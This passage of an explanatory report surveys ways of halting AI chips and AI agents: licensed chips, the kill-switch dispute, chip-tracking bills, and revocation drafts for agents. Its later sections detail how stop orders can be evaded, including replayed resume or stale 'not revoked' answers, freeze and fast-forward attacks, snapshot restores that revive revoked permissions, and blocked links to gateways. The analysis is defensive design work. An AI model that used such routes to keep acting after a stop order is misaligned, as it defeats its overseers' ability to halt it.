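Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and that deployment could begin within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, still rates off-switches built into the hardware as "requires R&D", its category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. It says Petrie's scattered blocks benefit from redundancy, but each one is physically exposed, with no single tamper-proof boundary around them all.

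The time estimates go back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS that proposed operating licences which a manufacturer or regulator renews periodically. It noted that companies already use such licences for some hardware, but that commercial versions are not built to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that the necessary work would take 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for the new chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a half to eight years. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would keep working for years with few or no such controls, but that very few companies would have to cooperate, essentially Nvidia for design and TSMC for manufacturing.

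A chip can be designed to keep running slowly after its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences as temporary passwords for a set amount of computing, after which the chip either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Ansari summarises a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. That would make large-scale AI training impractical but leave the owner enough performance to save work and request a new licence.

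### The dispute over kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects any built-in off-switch, calling it a single point of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It compares such a switch to a car dealership keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws.

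The Clipper chip is a poor comparison because it let the government read private messages, whereas a security block receives only licences, and the owner can see every exchange. The objection about a single point of failure is stronger. Petrie's thousands of blocks protect against unauthorised use, but all depend on the same authoriser, and an attack on its keys could halt a million chips at once. Nvidia also notes that its processors are in CT scanners and air-traffic radar, where a halt could be dangerous. CNAS would apply licences mainly to specialised data centre chips, which excludes most of that equipment, but hospitals and airports also rely on services that run in data centres.

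Suspicion of hidden switches already affects sales. A reader commented under Schneier on Security's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) that remote management technology would not work in a Chinese server farm that blocks outside connections. It would then either do nothing or disable the chip. Petrie chooses to disable the chip, which makes the switch effective against smugglers but hard to sell to anyone who distrusts the authoriser. Ansari considers this political objection the main one and remote disablement politically speculative. Requiring several countries to agree before a chip is disabled might help, but nobody has designed a detailed arrangement for this.

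American legislation has so far avoided off-switches. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, is about finding smuggled chips (Congressional Budget Office, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, written by supporters, says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the clause it quotes says only that nobody may read the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, so a maker could still add one voluntarily. *Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, criticized the bill for also ordering a study of further mechanisms, possibly including a kill switch. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, says the March version ensures that required mechanisms do not affect how chips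 function. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that any enhanced mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

One of the checks the bill would accept is a freshness check. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay gives an upper limit on the chip's distance. The relay attack that opens cars with hands-free entry doesn't work here, because forwarding the challenge to a smuggled chip takes extra time and makes the chip look farther away. CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. The check can reveal that a chip has gone missing but doesn't stop the chip from running.

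Nvidia has partly changed its position on location tracking. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company announced on 30 November 2026 that cloud providers outside the US that rent out its chips must use its tool for showing where each chip is. Three days later, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip export bills for the annual defence package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

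Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, had earlier planned a bill to prevent unlicensed chips from booting, according to Reuters' *US Lawmaker Targets Nvidia Chip Smuggling*. He now intends to introduce one in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, with a check before a chip can connect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). A check made only at connection would not stop a shielded, offline chip, the case Petrie designed for, unless the licence also expired.

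## AI agents: stop orders across copies, restarts and old status answers

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by calling tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a payment service. Anyone who controls an agent can copy it to a hundred servers, or save its memory today and restart it from that point next month. A smuggled chip, by contrast, may be hard to reach but is a single object.

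Most of the proposals from 2026 therefore send the stop order to the services the agent calls, which then refuse its requests. Engineers call this revocation. A revoked agent may keep computing, but it can't send email or spend money through any service that checks for revocation.

### Fresh tool calls and an undated status record

*Agent Identity Protocol* (Cao and Arango Gutierrez, 2026) describes a registry, which lists agents and their public keys, and a proxy, which sits between an agent and its tools. For every call, the agent signs its identifier, the tool's name, a hash (a short fingerprint) of the arguments, a random number and the time. The proxy verifies the signature, then refuses the call if it has seen the random number before, or if the time is more than 300 seconds old or more than 30 seconds ahead. INK's agents use the same limits. The agent chooses the random number, which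 the draft calls a nonce, so the number shows only that this proxy has not seen the call before.

The signed message also doesn't name the intended proxy. If two copies of an agent run behind two proxies with separate memories, an attacker can record a call at one proxy and replay it once at the other within five minutes. The draft's design for server clusters avoids this by giving the proxies a shared store.

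To stop an agent, its owner tells the registry to revoke it. The registry changes the agent's status from "active" to "revoked" and sends an event to every proxy that subscribes. Other proxies refresh their information at least every 60 seconds, so a revoked agent can continue for up to a minute. At 100 calls a second, that is 6,000 calls. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) proposes limiting how many operations an agent can perform on outdated permission, instead of how long it can use that permission, so that a fast agent gets no more calls than a slow one.

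The registry's record has weaker protection than the tool calls. It contains the agent's keys, owner and status, but no signature and no time of issue. A proxy that connects directly to the registry can rely on TLS, but one that gets the record through a cache or mirror can't tell whether an "active" status is a minute old or a week old. The draft also has no rule for what a proxy should do when it fails to refresh the record. If the proxy keeps using its last copy, anyone who can cut its connection to the registry can keep a revoked agent working.

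The registry's interface has no operation for reinstating a revoked agent, so there is no resume order to replay. The owner has to register a new agent.

### A kill switch that targets a name

AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft specification for governing AI agents, requires a kill switch that takes effect everywhere within 60 seconds. Its example order targets an agent called "soc-forensics" that an attacker has taken over. The order has six fields: the operation, the target's type, the target's name, the person who authorised it, the reason and a timestamp. It has no nonce, counter, expiry or signature.

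Only authorised people may use the switch, but the example order contains nothing that lets a receiver verify who sent it. The system that carries the order would have to provide that check. The timestamp does little to prevent replay, because the draft sets no maximum age for an order.

Most replays would have no effect, because revoking something twice must succeed without error and AEGIS never reactivates a revoked identity. But after the clean-up, the owner issues a new identity to a fresh instance of the agent, which keeps the old name. The example order targets that name, so unless the software ties the name to the old identity, anyone who replays the order can halt the replacement. Replaying an order that targets a person could do more damage, because it can halt every agent acting for them.

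*Portable Revocation Statements for Action-Bound Authorization Artifacts* (Schrock, 2026) describes signed statements that identify the permission they revoke by both an identifier and a hash of the action the permission covers. With the identifier alone, an attacker could replay an old revocation against a new permission issued under the same identifier.

### Signed revocation events

Schrock also applies different freshness rules to revocations and to claims that nothing has been revoked. Once a revocation has taken effect, a service must not reject it for being old. A claim that a permission is still good needs separate, authenticated evidence that is within an age limit set by the service. The same asymmetry applies to stop and resume orders, and it avoids the mistake in RCAN's ten-second limit.

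*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Singla, 2026), a different draft with the same name, treats the owner's revocation order similarly. The order carries a signature, a unique identifier and a timestamp. The registry refuses an order timestamped more than 300 seconds in the future, but may accept one of any age. If the same order arrives again, the registry returns the stored copy and does nothing else.

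The registry can then push a signed event to subscribed services, making the first attempt within five seconds. Singla sets a stricter rule here, requiring a service to refuse any event whose delivery time is more than 300 seconds from the service's own clock. A service whose clock is ten minutes wrong therefore refuses every event. It can still learn of the revocation if it checks the registry's published list or live answers.

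The most established of these systems is the Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol (CAEP). *AI Identity* (2026) explains that the OpenID Foundation standardised it to push events such as revoked tokens and changed credentials to the services that rely on them. It comes from ordinary login systems and was not designed specifically for agents.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested such a push on 16 cloud servers, including eight gateways that each stored an agent's permission. Keycloak, an open-source login server, sent a signed revocation to two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. The researchers then blocked the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers had stored and confirmed the event, so delivery appeared successful at the sender. The four cut-off gateways still let through all 112 calls assigned to them, out of 225 in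 total.

The proportion depends only on how the researchers divided the calls, so it does not estimate how often revocation fails. In all 30 rounds, and in a second full run on new servers, delivery looked successful while half the system did not act on the order. In a smaller test with a live agent, gateways that had missed the order allowed 344 calls, which had 145 effects on files and databases, while gateways that had received it refused all 31 calls. Liu and colleagues would call a revocation complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and an independent check finds no further effects during a set period.

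| Proposal | Protection of the stop order against replay | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and Arango Gutierrez | The connection to the registry | Individual draft, first version expired on 17 September 2026 |
| AEGIS | A timestamp without an age limit | Draft 0.1, April 2026 |
| Singla | Signature and unique identifier | Individual draft, third revision, expires on 12 December 2026 |
| Schrock | Signature and hash of the action | Individual draft, first revision, expires on 28 January 2027 |
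| CAEP | Signed events | Published standard, but Keycloak's support is experimental |

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's standards body, and submission does not imply IETF approval. There is little sign so far that anyone uses the four drafts in production.

### When the attacker replays "not revoked"

A pushed order can arrive within seconds, but a service that receives nothing can't tell whether nobody has revoked anything or somebody has blocked the message. If the service asks for the agent's current status instead, it notices when no answer comes and can refuse the call.

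Asking for an agent's status also changes which message an attacker wants to replay, from a stop order to an old answer saying that the agent is in good standing. That answer permits the agent to continue, so it needs the strict check used for resume orders.

Old status answers have been a problem for websites for years. A website proves its identity with a certificate signed by a certificate authority, which may have to revoke it early, for example after someone steals the site's key. Under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a browser asks the authority whether the certificate has been revoked and receives a signed answer that is valid for a limited time, often several days. According to the IETF's *Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Nonce Extension*, an attacker can use a copy of an old answer to make a revoked certificate look valid until the answer expires.

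The extension lets the browser send a nonce for the authority to repeat in its answer, but the authority may leave it out. Authorities prefer to sign answers in advance and give the same one to many visitors, so the answer can't contain each visitor's nonce. A browser that accepts answers without a nonce gets no protection from asking for one. Many browsers also connected anyway when no answer arrived, so an attacker could block the answer.

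The industry has since moved away from status answers. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* reports that in August 2023 certificate authorities and browser makers voted to make them optional, require published revocation lists and allow short-lived certificates. Let's Encrypt, a large free authority, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, since each status request revealed to the authority which site somebody was visiting. Replay was not the reason, and revocation lists don't prevent it, because an attacker can also resend an old list until it expires.

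Singla's draft uses both methods. For low-risk permissions, a service may rely on a signed list that expires within 15 minutes. Distribution servers may return an older list until it expires, so an attacker could also replay one until then. For riskier permissions, the service must ask the registry at every request and refuse the request if the registry is unreachable. The live answer includes the time of the check but no nonce from the service, and a "not revoked" answer has no signature of its own. Like the other draft's status record, that answer depends on TLS.

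### Credentials that expire in days or minutes

Let's Encrypt's *Upcoming Features* explains that its short-lived certificates expire so soon that they need no revocation information. They last six days, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* notes that Google Trust Services issues short-lived certificates too. In effect, each six-day certificate is a "not revoked" answer that anyone can repeat for six days. That is no fresher than many OCSP answers were, but an attacker gains nothing by blocking messages, since the certificate expires anyway.

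The drawback appears when the issuer fails. In May 2026 Let's Encrypt stopped issuing certificates for about two and a half hours, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). mySites.guru's *Let's Encrypt issuance halted* (2026) notes that six-day certificates renew about every two and a half days. That leaves about three and a half days in reserve, and a 12-hour outage would use a seventh of that.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) considers permissions that agents must renew every five minutes. If the issuer went down for two and a half hours, every agent would halt within five minutes and stay halted until the issuer recovered. The paper mostly prefers a status check at each transaction, accepting the extra delay in exchange for quick revocation.

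### Freeze and fast-forward attacks

The receiver of a software update, like the receiver of a status answer, needs to know whether it has the latest version. The Update Framework, a specification for distributing updates safely, describes two attacks that apply directly to stop orders.

In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps giving the receiver old information that is still correctly signed. If an agent's last order was "resume", an attacker who repeats it can hide a later stop indefinitely. A counter does not help, because the receiver never sees a higher number. The framework's defence is a small file that the publisher signs again at short intervals, with a new expiry each time. Once its copy expires, the receiver can detect that its information is out of date. A slow clock on the receiver prolongs the freeze.

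In a fast-forward attack, someone who has stolen a signing key issues a file with an enormous version number. The receiver stores that number and then refuses every genuine file that follows, because its version number is lower. A train would refuse genuine orders in the same way if it stored the highest possible timestamp from a forged stop. An agent would refuse all later stop orders, even after the forged order expired, because the expiry wouldn't remove the stored number.

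The framework's remedy is to replace the stolen key and have receivers delete the version numbers they stored under it. A higher-ranking key, usually kept offline, authorises the replacement. Deleting the numbers is safe because files signed with the old key no longer pass the signature check. An agent's owner would need to get the replacement to every copy, including those switched off at the time.

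### Order 43 and the restored copy

A restart can erase a satellite's counter. Software has a similar problem, except that the program loses only its recent memory. Suppose an operator sends an agent three numbered orders: 42 is a stop, 43 a resume and 44 another stop. After order 44, the agent's stored number L is 44, so it refuses a replay of 43.

Now someone starts a copy from a snapshot, a saved image of the agent and its memory. The result depends on when they saved it:

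| Snapshot saved after | L and state of the copy | Effect of a recorded order 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Order 42 (stop) | 42, halted | The copy accepts it and runs |
| Order 43 (resume) | 43, running | None, the copy is already running |
| Order 44 (stop) | 44, halted | The copy refuses it |

In the top row, the counter, the signature and the agent's code all work correctly, but the copy runs because 43 is higher than 42, even though stop 44 is in force. The case in the middle row can happen without an attacker. Resending order 44 would halt either copy, but the operator may not know that the copy exists.

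Requiring each resume to answer the latest stop does not help either, because order 43 answers stop 42, which is the latest stop in the copy's memory. A timestamp check can fail in the same way. A virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a real one) may start running again with its clock still showing the time of the snapshot, and order 43 looks current until the clock synchronises.

Even random challenges can repeat when an agent is restored from a snapshot. If the snapshot contains a challenge that the agent has issued but not yet received an answer to, a recorded answer will work in every copy. New challenges can also repeat. Ristenpart and Yilek showed in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (2010) that programs restored from a virtual-machine snapshot can generate the same "random" values again, and used this to compromise TLS sessions and obtain a server's signing key. A restored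 agent therefore has to draw new randomness from outside the snapshot before it issues a challenge.

If all copies of an agent accept orders addressed to "the agent", a resume order meant for one copy can start another that missed the last stop. Each copy therefore needs its own identity, and a resume order should name one copy and answer that copy's challenge. A stop order can safely address all copies at once. Shared identities also weaken dead-man's switches. Singla's registry can record regular heartbeats from an agent, but if two copies hold the same key, heartbeats from one keep the other's permission from expiring.

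### Permissions that return after a rewind

Agent software already has this problem, because many tools let users rewind an agent to an earlier point after a mistake. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who gets a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data. After the agent uses the approval, the employee rewinds it to the moment before the deletion, so it again holds an approval that seems unused. The employee then tells the agent to use that approval for a different customer.

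In tests with simulated services, Zheng and colleagues succeeded in reusing an approval in both attempts when the service checked only the signature. When the service kept its own record of used approvals, it rejected every reuse. Two attempts are very few, but the result is expected because a reused approval still has a valid signature. They also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar faults for all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. They propose using a second language model to recognise repeated actions, but have not yet tested this defence.

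Banning rollback would be impractical because operators need it to recover from errors. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, instead let a trusted monitor approve each rollback of a cloud application and record it in a log that reveals tampering. For agents, the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works offered any rollback mechanism, and warns that recovery can restore a revoked permission.

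### Three remedies compared

The most direct remedy is to keep the counter L in the service that carries out the agent's actions, where a restored agent can't turn it back. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) develops this into a ledger for agents that copy or modify themselves. The ledger gives each new or restored version a new number, even if its code is identical to an earlier one, and the version inherits no old authority. Copies share what remains of the original's budget. Otherwise, an agent allowed to spend 100 units could make two copies that spend 200 between them. Revoking an ancestor also disables its descendants, including any that were offline at the time.

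Zheng and colleagues' prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test decisions, in two different setups. It does not verify signatures or authenticate callers, so the tests cover only the bookkeeping. The proofs assume that the ledger never loses its state, but real services sometimes do. The paper cites a bug report for Vault, a widely used server for storing secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after the server was restored from a snapshot.

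Each copy can also halt when it starts and request its current status. It sends a new challenge and receives a signed answer with the latest order, number 44, so it stays halted and sets L to 44. But a program restored with its full memory skips its start-up steps and continues with whatever it was doing. Some virtual-machine systems provide an identifier that changes after a restore, which the agent can check. Without one, the agent has to request its status again before every important action.

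Permission that expires quickly lapses without a stop order. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials for sub-agents that lapse when the parent agent's heartbeat stops. IETF's *AIGA* (2026), another early draft, uses short-lived tokens that certify an agent's identity and the current state of its software. Expiry protects less well in software than in the AI chips, which lose their permission when they restart, because a software snapshot preserves the permission. The service should therefore check the expiry on its own clock, since the copy's clock may be as old as the snapshot.

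| Remedy | Recorded order 43 reaches the restored copy | The outside service is unreachable | How long a copy can act after stop 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter outside the copy | The service refuses the order | Actions that need the service fail | Until its next action through the service |
| Status request at start | The copy refuses, if it notices the restore and its challenge is new | The copy stays halted | Until it next asks |
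| Short-lived permission | The copy may run, but services refuse it after the expiry | The copy loses its permission at the expiry | Up to the lifetime of the permission |

An outside counter is the best choice for actions that already need a connection to a service, such as payments. Short-lived permissions limit the damage when a stop order doesn't reach every service. The status request is the weakest of the three on its own because it depends on the agent's own software, and anyone who modifies that software can remove the check.

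All three work only where the agent needs something from outside. Cao and Arango Gutierrez acknowledge that their proxy can't stop an agent that sends its calls by another route. A copy that only processes files on its owner's computer needs no outside service, so a revocation would not affect it unless its chip also required a licence.
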